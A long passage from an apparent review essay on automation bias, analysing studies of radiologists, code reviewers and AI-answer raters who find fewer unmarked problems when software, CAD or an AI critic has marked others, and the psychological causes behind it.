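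The bottom row of the table calls for caution because readers with CAD also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, and a correct mark should hardly make a cancer harder to catch. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the two groups differed in some other way. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Subtracting nine points as a crude allowance for this difference leaves a loss of 16 points on cancers with no mark, or 12 if the undetectable ones are excluded, and only three or four points on cancers with marks in the wrong place. If the correct marks helped at all, the allowance should be larger and the estimated losses smaller. The group with CAD had better formal qualifications, though, as 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with 6 of the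 19 without CAD.

Readers with CAD also correctly decided not to recall more of the healthy patients whose images had no marks, 94% compared with 88% without CAD. They seem to have taken an unmarked image as reassurance, which led them to recall fewer healthy women but also to miss more cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers may have stopped searching early, or may have noticed something but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

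The procedure gives some support to the second explanation. The marks were on a separate printout, and the researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at it. Readers who followed that instruction searched the films before learning what was marked. However, the researchers did not track eye movements, and readers who expected help may have searched quickly the first time.

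Few of the readers seem to have realised how much worse the software had become. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five thought the marks had been more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues found a smaller loss. They had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, according to Patient Care Online's 2006 article *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. For cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, sensitivity to unmarked lesions was 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. Sensitivity to marked lesions hardly changed, from 82.7% without CAD to 83.1% with it. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year, and the difference between marked and unmarked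 lesions was statistically significant in both periods.

This is better evidence than the comparison of two separate groups. A loss of 7.3 points means that the radiologists missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers they would have caught alone. They gained almost nothing on the marked cancers, because they caught most of those without help. Overall sensitivity fell only from 63.2% to 62.0%, a drop that few people would have noticed.

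The cancers that the software missed were also much harder for the radiologists to find. Comparing the 30.1% with the radiologists' overall unassisted sensitivity would therefore have overstated the loss as 33 points rather than 7.

### Laboratory searches

Large experiments with radiologists are hard to run because radiologists have little time and cancer is rare in screening. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened in Britain has cancer, so a realistic test needs thousands of images to include a few dozen cancers. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues instead used untrained volunteers, 24 in each experiment. They pasted images of real tumours into mammograms of healthy breasts and drew a red box to simulate the CAD mark.

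In the easier task, people searched for one particular cancer they had seen in advance. In the harder one, they searched for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. Each task had one group with no software and another with the boxes. The boxes surrounded 60% of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20% and were absent for the other 20%. The table gives the share of cancers that people missed when only 2% of images contained one.

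| | One known cancer | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| Group without software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Group with boxes: box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Group with boxes: box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Group with boxes: no box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |

In the easier task, people using the software missed two and a half times as many cancers on images without a box as people who had never had it. When there was no cancer and no box, they also responded correctly faster, in 0.67 seconds compared with 0.93 seconds in the group without software. They seem to have searched for less time and then missed more cancers, as we would expect if the software reduced their initiative.

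Results from the harder task appear to contradict this. People using the software again dismissed healthy images without a box faster than the group without software (1.37 seconds versus 1.82), but they missed slightly fewer of the cancers on unboxed images (16.3% versus 20.0%).

The reason may be that they had become readier to report a mass whether or not there was one. They did so on 32.2% of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13.1% of healthy images in the group without software. People who report masses more freely will catch more cancers by luck. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish images that contain a target from images that don't. It converts the share of targets caught and the share of false alarms to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

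Without software: z(0.800) − z(0.131) ≈ 0.84 + 1.12 = 1.96

With software, images without a box: z(0.837) − z(0.322) ≈ 0.98 + 0.46 = 1.44

Applying the formula to group averages gives only a rough answer, but it suggests that people were worse at telling the images apart once they had the boxes, even though their miss rate stayed stable.

The comparison has weaknesses. It used two separate groups, and the people with boxes searched 5,000 images over five sessions while those without searched 1,000. The extra searching could have made them faster with practice or careless from boredom. Volunteers who risk nothing by missing a cancer may also behave differently from radiologists. Kunar and colleagues pointed to an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in unmarked areas, but few radiologists took part.

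Their most interesting result for radiology is that people misjudged more of the cancers they found when a box marked somewhere else on the image. After reporting a mass in the harder task, participants had to classify it as cancerous or benign. They correctly classified 74% of the cancers they found on images without a box, but only 60% of those they found outside a box. The search was over by then, so the misplaced box must have affected their judgement. Alberdi and colleagues suspected something similar of their readers.

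In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of people searching for a letter among similar shapes. The software marked 75% of the targets. In both experiments, people with the marks looked at a smaller share of the display than people without them. In the first, where the marks mainly showed where a target might be, people with the marks also missed more of the unmarked targets. In the second, where the marks helped to show what an item was, they did not miss more, even though they looked at less of the display.

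### What radiologists' eyes did

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, combined eye tracking with a direct test on unmarked cancers. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had also falsely marked 14 healthy patients' mammograms and correctly left six unmarked.

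On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader went from catching ten to catching five or six. Every reader probably did worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p value of 0.002 from Taib and colleagues' paired test. If they ran the test on the ten readers' scores, that is the lowest value it could produce (2 in 1,024), and it would mean that all ten scores fell.

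The change in searching was much smaller. On the same cancers, readers' fixation rate fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. AuntMinnie reports that cases without marks took a median of 25 seconds. Over that time, the difference comes to less than one fixation. In the journal article, as quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers argued that reduced search effort had led to undetected lesions. That may be partly true, since the missing fixation could have been the one that would have landed on the cancer. But a 6% fall is a weak explanation for missing nearly half of the cancers that readers had caught before, and it doesn't show whether they looked at the cancers and dismissed them.

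Reports disagree about which cases account for the drop in fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes it to the cancers that the AI missed. The researchers' conference abstract attributes it to the healthy cases with false marks. Their journal article does too, in a passage quoted by Hall that describes a quicker and more superficial review of false prompts. The drop therefore occurred with false marks and is not evidence about unmarked cancers.

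On those falsely marked cases, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, even though false marks might be expected to cause false alarms. One of the published examples suggests an explanation. The AI had placed three marks on an image from a healthy woman, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, and two did with it. Readers may have found the low scores reassuring. If they also found an unmarked image reassuring, the same habit would explain both results, and it would affect how they judge what they see at least as much as how they search.

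Readers may also have become more reluctant to request further tests by the second round, with or without the AI. The study can't exclude this because everyone read unaided first. The 26 correctly marked cancers would be a good check, since general reluctance should have led readers to request tests for fewer of those too. On the other hand, familiarity with the cases may have hidden part of the drop in detection.

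Taib and colleagues also deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the test set. The AI had missed 35% of the cancers in the set, so the study cannot show how many cancers an ordinary screening service would miss. The readers had little experience of working with AI. With practice, they might learn to distrust an image that the AI left unmarked, but long experience of good software could equally make them rely on it more.

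### Less of the breast, more of the cancer

A year earlier, Gommers and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, but they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time did not change significantly.

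The readers' accuracy improved. Gommers and colleagues measured it by the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, which rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers described the change as a more efficient search.

The overall gain is compatible with a large loss on unmarked cancers, because the averages combine cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed. The 12 radiologists made 900 readings of cancers in each condition, and they caught the cancer in 735 without the AI and 785 with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI had missed 8 of the 75 cancers, and that sensitivity to those fell by 32 points, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers. The radiologists would then catch the cancer in about 31 fewer of the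 96 readings of those 8 cancers. A gain of about ten points on the other 67 would more than offset that loss and produce the observed total.

The two studies probably differ mainly in their mix of cases. Taib and colleagues reported cancers that the AI had missed, while Gommers and colleagues reported all cancers together. Readers can safely cover less of the rest of the breast when the AI has marked the cancer, but an unmarked cancer is in the area they are covering less.

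The radiologists in the 2025 study could also choose when to turn the marks on. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a report on the study, notes that they covered more of the breast before turning them on than afterwards. That early look may have protected them somewhat. The same report found no significant change in search, recognition or decision errors, but readers missed relatively few cancers, so the breakdown of those misses would have to shift a good deal to reach significance.

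Gommers thought that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). The same reassurance may have led each of the readers in Taib and colleagues' study to miss several cancers. Gommers acknowledged that relying on wrong AI output could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk fairly low because such systems perform about as well as radiologists. This is a fair argument about how often the problem arises, but it doesn't make an unmarked cancer any easier to catch.

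Radiologists do seem to read such cases faster in routine work. In a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The tagged examinations were presumably easier to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the tag.

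### When marks make people look for longer

Marks can also lengthen a search. In a study of CT colonography, which turns a scan of the bowel into a simulated flight through it, 42 readers watched 15 videos with and without CAD marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reported that readers looked at polyps sooner and for longer with the marks, especially if they were inexperienced. Readers identified 87% of the polyps with the marks and 74% without.

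But each video contained only one polyp, which was marked in the marked version, so the readers were spending longer on what the software had already found. The researchers asked whether someone might miss an unmarked polyp while a marked one was on the screen, which their videos could not test. This would be a particular danger in a moving view, because the unmarked polyp could leave the screen before the reader noticed it. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, still saw the result as a reason to be vigilant when using CAD rather than to avoid it.

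A small study of chest X-rays shows that eye measures can be badly misleading when they come only from marked images. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 images, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. Of the 120 images with a lesion, 96 had a box around it. The other 24 lesions were unmarked, though 12 of those images had a box elsewhere. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity, but had arranged the boxes themselves.

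On the 96 correctly marked images, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes than without them and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues described the readers as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly. They contrasted this with the narrower search that Gommers and colleagues had seen, and suggested that the effect of marks may depend on the type of image and the task. The readers always saw the images with boxes first, so they may also have been slower because the images were new to them.

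The main eye-tracking analysis left out the 24 unmarked lesions, but the published percentages make it possible to work out how many of them each radiologist caught:

| | Unmarked lesions caught without boxes | Unmarked lesions caught with boxes | All lesions caught without boxes | All lesions caught with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 81 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
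| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 95 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 72 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

All three radiologists had almost the same total with the boxes. Radiologists 1 and 3 caught slightly more of the unmarked lesions with the boxes than without them, perhaps because they read more slowly. Radiologist 2 had been the best of the three without the boxes, but caught almost none of the unmarked lesions with them. This reader agreed with nearly every correct box and accepted most of the false ones on healthy images. Yet on the marked images, the only ones in the main analysis, Radiologist 2 also took longer and covered more of the lungs when the boxes were shown.

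## Reviewing code and written answers

No test reveals every problem in a computer program, whereas a biopsy can prove that a radiologist missed a cancer. Reviewers may object to a wrong calculation, a slow method or a long function, and competent reviewers can disagree about whether a long function is a problem. Written answers raise the same difficulty, since someone can always fault a summary for leaving something out. Without a complete list of problems, researchers can count what people find but can't calculate what share they miss. Counts are especially hard to interpret when people start from an AI's list, because they can no longer find the problems on that list for themselves.

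### Restoring a denominator

The usual solution is to plant faults in code or an answer, then calculate the share that reviewers report. This measures recall only for planted faults, which may differ from natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. These bugs were more severe on average than natural ones that people had already caught, and harder to spot.

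Researchers can also wait until real problems are discovered. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers had either caught in review or fixed later, and traced the bugs fixed later to the code changes that introduced them. Such a list leaves out any bugs that nobody has noticed. The researchers filtered reviewers' comments rather than using them all as the reference list, because human comments include quibbles and omit valid points.

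### Starting from an AI code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs (six projects, each in both Java and Python), with between one and seven problems per program. Some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. About 70% made the code harder to maintain without making it incorrect, for example by duplicating part of it.

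The 29 developers had been programming for 11 years on average. They wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the manual condition they had only the code. In the large language model (LLM) condition they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the perfect-review condition they started from comments that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote these comments, used ChatGPT to rephrase them, and told the developers that they were automatically generated. Each condition covered the same programs equally often.

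| | Manual | LLM review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the supplied review | – | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All problems in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
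| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems, yet the final reviews contained no more than the ones people wrote from scratch. If reviewers kept every correct suggestion, their yield on the problems GPT-4 had missed was

(50 − 42) / (100 − 42) = 8/58 ≈ 14%

or about one in seven. This figure is rough because it subtracts a mean from a median. With so few planted problems per program, one find can also move a score a long way. In a program with two, for example, a reviewer can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

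Reviewers may not have kept every correct suggestion either. They kept 7.1 of 8.8 suggestions, or 81%, though Tufano and colleagues also give a figure of 89%. If they kept only 81% of the correct ones, GPT-4 supplied 34 of the 50 points and the reviewers found the other 16 themselves, which would raise their yield to 28%. The true yield is probably closer to 14%, since people kept nearly every suggestion in the perfect reviews.

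Tufano and colleagues didn't report what share of the problems GPT-4 identified were also found by manual reviewers. But manual and assisted reviewers had equal total recall, so any gain from assistance on the problems GPT-4 identified must be offset by an equal loss on the ones it missed. If manual reviewers found 60% of the problems GPT-4 would have identified, those would account for 25 of the 50 percentage points in their total recall. The other 25 points would come from problems GPT-4 would have missed, which means manual reviewers would have found 43% of those, compared with 14% for assisted reviewers. There would be no loss only if manual reviewers had found as many of the problems GPT-4 identified as assisted reviewers kept. That is unlikely, since manual reviewers found about half of the planted problems overall.

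The experiment was too small to establish that the totals were equal. After adjustment for the program, the type of problem and the reviewer's experience, the odds of reporting a planted problem were almost identical in the manual and LLM conditions. But the 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues acknowledged that the study might lack statistical power, but they still thought the evidence of bias was strong enough to recommend showing people an AI review only after they have written their own.

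### Why counting additions exaggerates the loss

A simpler measure is the number of problems reviewers added themselves. With the LLM review, they added 4.7 on average (11.8 − 7.1), while manual reviewers found 7.7, which looks like a drop of 39%.

However, some of those 7.7 problems would have been on GPT-4's list. Someone who starts from the list cannot add them again, so they should not count in the baseline. If a manual reviewer finds seven problems and GPT-4 would have named three of them, only the other four should count. An average overlap of three problems per review would remove the apparent drop.

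The perfect reviews show how much this overlap can matter, because they listed only planted problems. Each program had about four of these, and manual reviewers found about half. So roughly two of the 7.7 problems they found would have been on the list, leaving 5.7 that weren't. Reviewers who started from the perfect list added 5.6 (9.6 − 4.0). Overlap accounts for almost all of the apparent drop in that condition, so a complete list of the planted problems doesn't seem to have stopped people from looking for others.

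To make the same correction for the LLM condition, someone would have to match each manual finding to GPT-4's list, which is possible because Tufano and colleagues published their data. The estimate from planted problems avoids the overlap because it counts only the planted problems that GPT-4 missed. Though approximate, it is better evidence of reduced initiative than the count of additions.

The planted problems were also more serious. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the other problems that manual reviewers found, and 1.6 for GPT-4's other suggestions. The two raters agreed only modestly, but the order makes sense. In one low-rated comment, GPT-4 called a method interesting and its logic sound, then suggested adding explanatory comments. GPT-4 had missed the hexadecimal bug. A review that lists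 four more problems may therefore be longer without being much more useful.

Reviewers who started from the same list also tended to comment on the same code. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in each condition, but the 24 manual reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the LLM condition and 407 for the perfect reviews. Shared suggestions would produce some of this difference, so it doesn't show that any single reviewer read less. The overlap matters when a team assigns several people to the same code hoping they will notice different things.

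Reviews took about 14 minutes longer on average with GPT-4's comments than without them, although the difference was not statistically significant. People had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when all the comments were right. Their confidence in the finished review was similar in all three conditions, averaging between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5.

### When one comment helps people find more

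Suggestions can also remind people to look for something. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The others saw no comment.

In one of the code changes, the comment warned that the program would crash if it received an empty value, a type of bug reviewers rarely check for. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the other bug of the same type, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who did not. In the other code change, the comment was about a more familiar type of bug and made no significant difference.

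The bug of a different type is a better test of whether the comment narrowed people's search. In the code change with the empty-value bugs, 14 of the 21 people shown the comment found it (67%), compared with 14 of the 17 who weren't (82%). Spadini and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.275) and concluded that comments work as reminders without distracting people from other bugs. The evidence that comments don't distract people is weak, because groups of 21 and 17 are too small to confirm or rule out a fall of 15 points, which is about as large as the one among Levy and colleagues' clinicians.

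The result is compatible with a loss in Tufano and colleagues' LLM condition, because a list of nine problems might look like a finished review in a way that one comment on one bug doesn't. If it does, people have less reason to think that any problems remain.

### Critiques of AI answers

AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters overlook flaws, the training can reward answers that merely look good. Researchers have therefore built models that point out flaws to the raters. It would be a particular problem here if raters searched less for themselves, because they could then miss the same flaws the model misses.

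In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked raters to write as many critiques as they could of summaries of long passages. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could use any of them with a click. Raters with help submitted about 50% more critiques. They used about as many model critiques as the raters without help wrote in total.

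People who had the model's help submitted about 1.5 times as many critiques as those without it, but about two thirds of these came from the model. They therefore wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as people working alone.

Raters who write fewer critiques of their own when they have help may only be skipping points the model already made. Suppose a rater would have written six critiques alone, but with help submits nine, six from the model and three of their own. If three of the model's critiques make points the rater would have made anyway, nothing is lost and the model has added three points. If only one does, the total is still nine, but two of the points the rater would have made are missing.

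Saunders and colleagues also planted flaws, by asking people to write misleading summaries and record what was wrong with them. Raters caught the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The 45% includes flaws that the model had named, so the rate at which raters found flaws themselves depends on how often the model named them. If the model named the flaw in 25 of every 100 summaries and raters always used that critique, they found 20 of the remaining 75 themselves, or 27%, the same as the overall rate without help. If it named the flaw in 35, they found only 10 of the remaining 65, or 15%.

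The writers of the misleading summaries judged how many critiques were both valid and novel. They found 0.24 per summary when raters had help and 0.18 when they didn't, which gives no sign that help reduced the number. But the difference is smaller than its standard error, and the count may include critiques that the model suggested. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques that each rater saw, used and wrote, along with the intended flaws. Other researchers could use these data to select the summaries whose flaw the model missed and compare raters with and without help.

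The instructions may also have affected how hard people looked. The researchers told raters to take as long as they needed to cover all possible critiques, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed to write them. A rater with eight ready-made critiques could reasonably read less of the passage.

McAleese and colleagues later built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques either from scratch or starting from the model's comments. Those who started from the model's comments kept them unchanged or removed them more often than they edited the wording or added comments of their own.

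The results fit that division of work. On natural bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and petty objections than the model's, so people seem to have contributed mainly by filtering its comments. But they may have had little left to add, because contractors working alone caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. The comprehensiveness scores also came from other contractors' judgements, not from a count of what each person added.

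AI critiques can help reviewers find considerably more problems. When CriticGPT critiqued answers that a first rater had called flawless, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a substantial problem. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem.

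### Topics in policy interviews

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first identified the topics in their assigned interviews. Two working alone listed 14 and 21 topics. The other two saw a list of 22 topics from a version of GPT-4 and ended with 14 and 12, most of them from that list. They edited the list mainly by merging and deleting topics.

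All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that the LLM had missed and the unassisted pair had considered important, such as policing and surveillance. This is consistent with reduced initiative, but with only two people per group, differences between the interviews or between the experts' habits could easily explain the result.

The experts next assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four other interviews. Each did one interview alone and another starting from the LLM's assignments. Their average agreement with the LLM, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

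Choi and colleagues attributed the higher agreement to anchoring. On its own, it shows that people accepted more of the LLM's labels, not that they found less for themselves. But the published figures also make it possible to estimate how many labels the experts added. Let P be the share of the LLM's labels that the expert also used, and R the share of the expert's labels that the LLM had proposed. For every 100 labels from the LLM, the expert used 100 × P/R labels in all, and the number that the LLM had not proposed was

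100 × (P/R − P)

| Interview | Unproposed labels, expert alone | Unproposed labels, expert with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 16 |
| 6 | 29 | 26 |
| 7 | 26 | 8 |
| 8 | 45 | 26 |
| Average | 31 | 19 |

The number of labels that didn't match the LLM's fell in all four interviews, by 38% on average. Overlap with the LLM's labels can't explain the drop, because the calculation excludes matching labels in both conditions. This is one of the closest measures in this literature to a direct count of what people add.

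The comparison is small and imperfect. A different expert handled each interview in each condition, and the count would fall in all four cases by chance one time in sixteen. The study had no reference list for checking whether the missing labels were right. Experts may sometimes have accepted the LLM's label in place of a similar one, which would lower the count without losing much.

### Better tools, but few new counts

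All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and AI reviewers have improved greatly since. In Yang and colleagues' tests on open-source code, the top five comments of the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included 71.9% of the human-verified bugs. A reviewer using Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 47.7% five months earlier. The newer reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that developers had caught before accepting the code and 64.2% of those found later. AI reviewers did much worse on one company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowing the wider project.

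When people find fewer of the unsuggested problems, total recall falls less if the software flags a larger share of all problems. If unsuggested recall falls by 30 points, total recall falls by 17 points when the software flags 42% of problems, but by only 8 when it flags 72%. However, people may search even less when they expect the software to have found nearly everything. The bugs it misses are also likely to be difficult, since Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that require reasoning across distant parts of the code.

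No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give people a current AI's list of problems and count what else they find. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants resolved just 28 of 71 such defects, although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

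People who resolved a defect spent almost twice as long on the task, although some of that time presumably went on the repair. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time, but the lower figure comes from only six people. The study also had no list of suggested problems and no group that reviewed the same code without the agent. The overall rate of 39% therefore means that people missed many defects, but it isn't evidence that the agent made them miss more.

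Records of real projects show that human reviewers are commenting less, but not why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. On other changes, they were making 46% as many. Reviewers may have been searching less, but the code may also have improved, or changes may have become longer, with more routine lines.

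Recent studies of how people supervise AI mostly measure whether people reach the right answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), two experiments found no overall advantage from more elaborate ways of consulting an AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They improved much less on questions the AI got wrong.

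In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether individual AI-written sentences were accurate. People relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence it had gathered. These results are useful for understanding commission errors, but the researchers chose which sentence to check, so a person who would have overlooked an error elsewhere in the answer could still get a perfect score.

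## Why people find less when some items are marked

The experiments on notes, images and code measured what people missed, but few of them could show why. Psychologists had studied most of the likely causes long before AI reviewers existed. Marks may draw people's eyes away from the rest of the page, make a search feel finished, or make other possibilities harder to think of. The items left unmarked may be so rare that people stop expecting them. People may also rely on whoever made the marks, or look at the unmarked material without taking it in. They may also decide that more searching isn't worth the effort, which could explain several of the other causes. These causes can work together, but they should produce larger losses under different conditions.

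### Marks draw the eyes

A bright box attracts attention even when people are trying to look elsewhere. While they look at it, they aren't searching the unmarked area, so that area gets fewer fixations and some of the items there get none.

Some evidence for this comes from contrast dye, which doctors inject to make possible abnormalities stand out on an X-ray. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on searches with more than one target, describes a study in which the dye made radiologists more likely to miss a second abnormality. The researchers speculated that the bright areas had drawn attention away from the dimmer ones. Gommers and colleagues' gaze results are consistent with this, since radiologists looked at less of the breast when they had AI.

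People often look at the items they miss, which suggests that distraction isn't the main cause, since it would mostly keep them from looking at those items at all. In a study where people searched for letters on a screen, they had looked at about half of the items they missed. In a study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

Distraction also requires a mark on the image. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, the gap between readers with and without CAD was widest for cancers on images with no marks. Those images looked the same to both groups, so a mark can't have drawn anyone's eyes away from the cancer.

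Changing the marks would test this explanation. If it is right, a plain list beside the image should do less harm than bright boxes, and a box around healthy tissue should distract people about as much as a box around a cancer.

### The search feels finished

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that finding one abnormality made them more likely to miss another. They called this *satisfaction of search* because they assumed that readers were satisfied with the first find and stopped looking. Software that marks items could have the same effect, because each mark a reviewer confirms is a small success and a page full of confirmed marks looks complete.

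For decades the evidence for early stopping was poor. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1991 study in which researchers added an artificial nodule to some chest X-rays. Radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities on the altered X-rays, but spent about as long on those images as on the others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, concluded from this that the idea of early stopping was wrong.

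However, total time includes the time people spend on the first abnormality. In a later study, readers paged through chest CT scans, some with an added nodule. The nodule barely changed their total time, but they spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan, where they might have found something else.

Hollingworth and colleagues measured search time separately from the time people spent reporting what they had found. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 volunteers to find every face in 60 scenes, each of which contained up to two. The volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces that were alone in a scene, but only 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone, but 12.8 seconds when they found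 the obvious face and missed the faint one. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version at a conference, and the share of faint faces they found fell further, from 68.5% when the face was alone to 50.0% when there was also an obvious one.

Volunteers who searched for longer after finding an obvious face tended to lose less (r = −0.32). This correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people, though scores based on 12 scenes of each kind are noisy. Stopping sooner was also partly reasonable, because four fifths of the scenes contained at least one face, but only a third of those with an obvious face contained a second.

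Studies can easily overestimate this kind of loss because researchers often count only the scenes in which people found the obvious target first. That leaves out scenes where the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the faint targets in the remaining scenes are harder to find than average. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that this selection can create an apparent loss where none exists. When the researchers corrected for it, the effect in two of their own data sets was no longer significant.

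Their correction estimates how often people would find the faint target if the obvious one did no harm. Let p be the share of faint targets people find when there is no other target. Let q be the share of scenes with both targets found in which the obvious one came first. The expected rate is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

In the forest scenes, p was 0.583 and q was about 0.88, which gives 55%. The volunteers found 46%, so selection doesn't explain the loss. An experiment that counted only the items reviewers add after dealing with the software's marks would need a similar correction.

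Adamo and colleagues give more weight to the idea that keeping the first target in mind uses up memory and attention. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it, whereas boxes on a page usually stay there.

If early stopping is the cause, reviewers who see marks should spend less time on the unmarked parts, and telling them how many items remain should reduce the loss. Another study in the review supports this, since people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

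### What the software leaves is rare

Software that marks most of the items leaves few for the person to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Suppose that one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer, and the software marks nine cancers in ten. Only one mammogram in a thousand then contains a cancer that the reader has to find without a mark.

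In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered displays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

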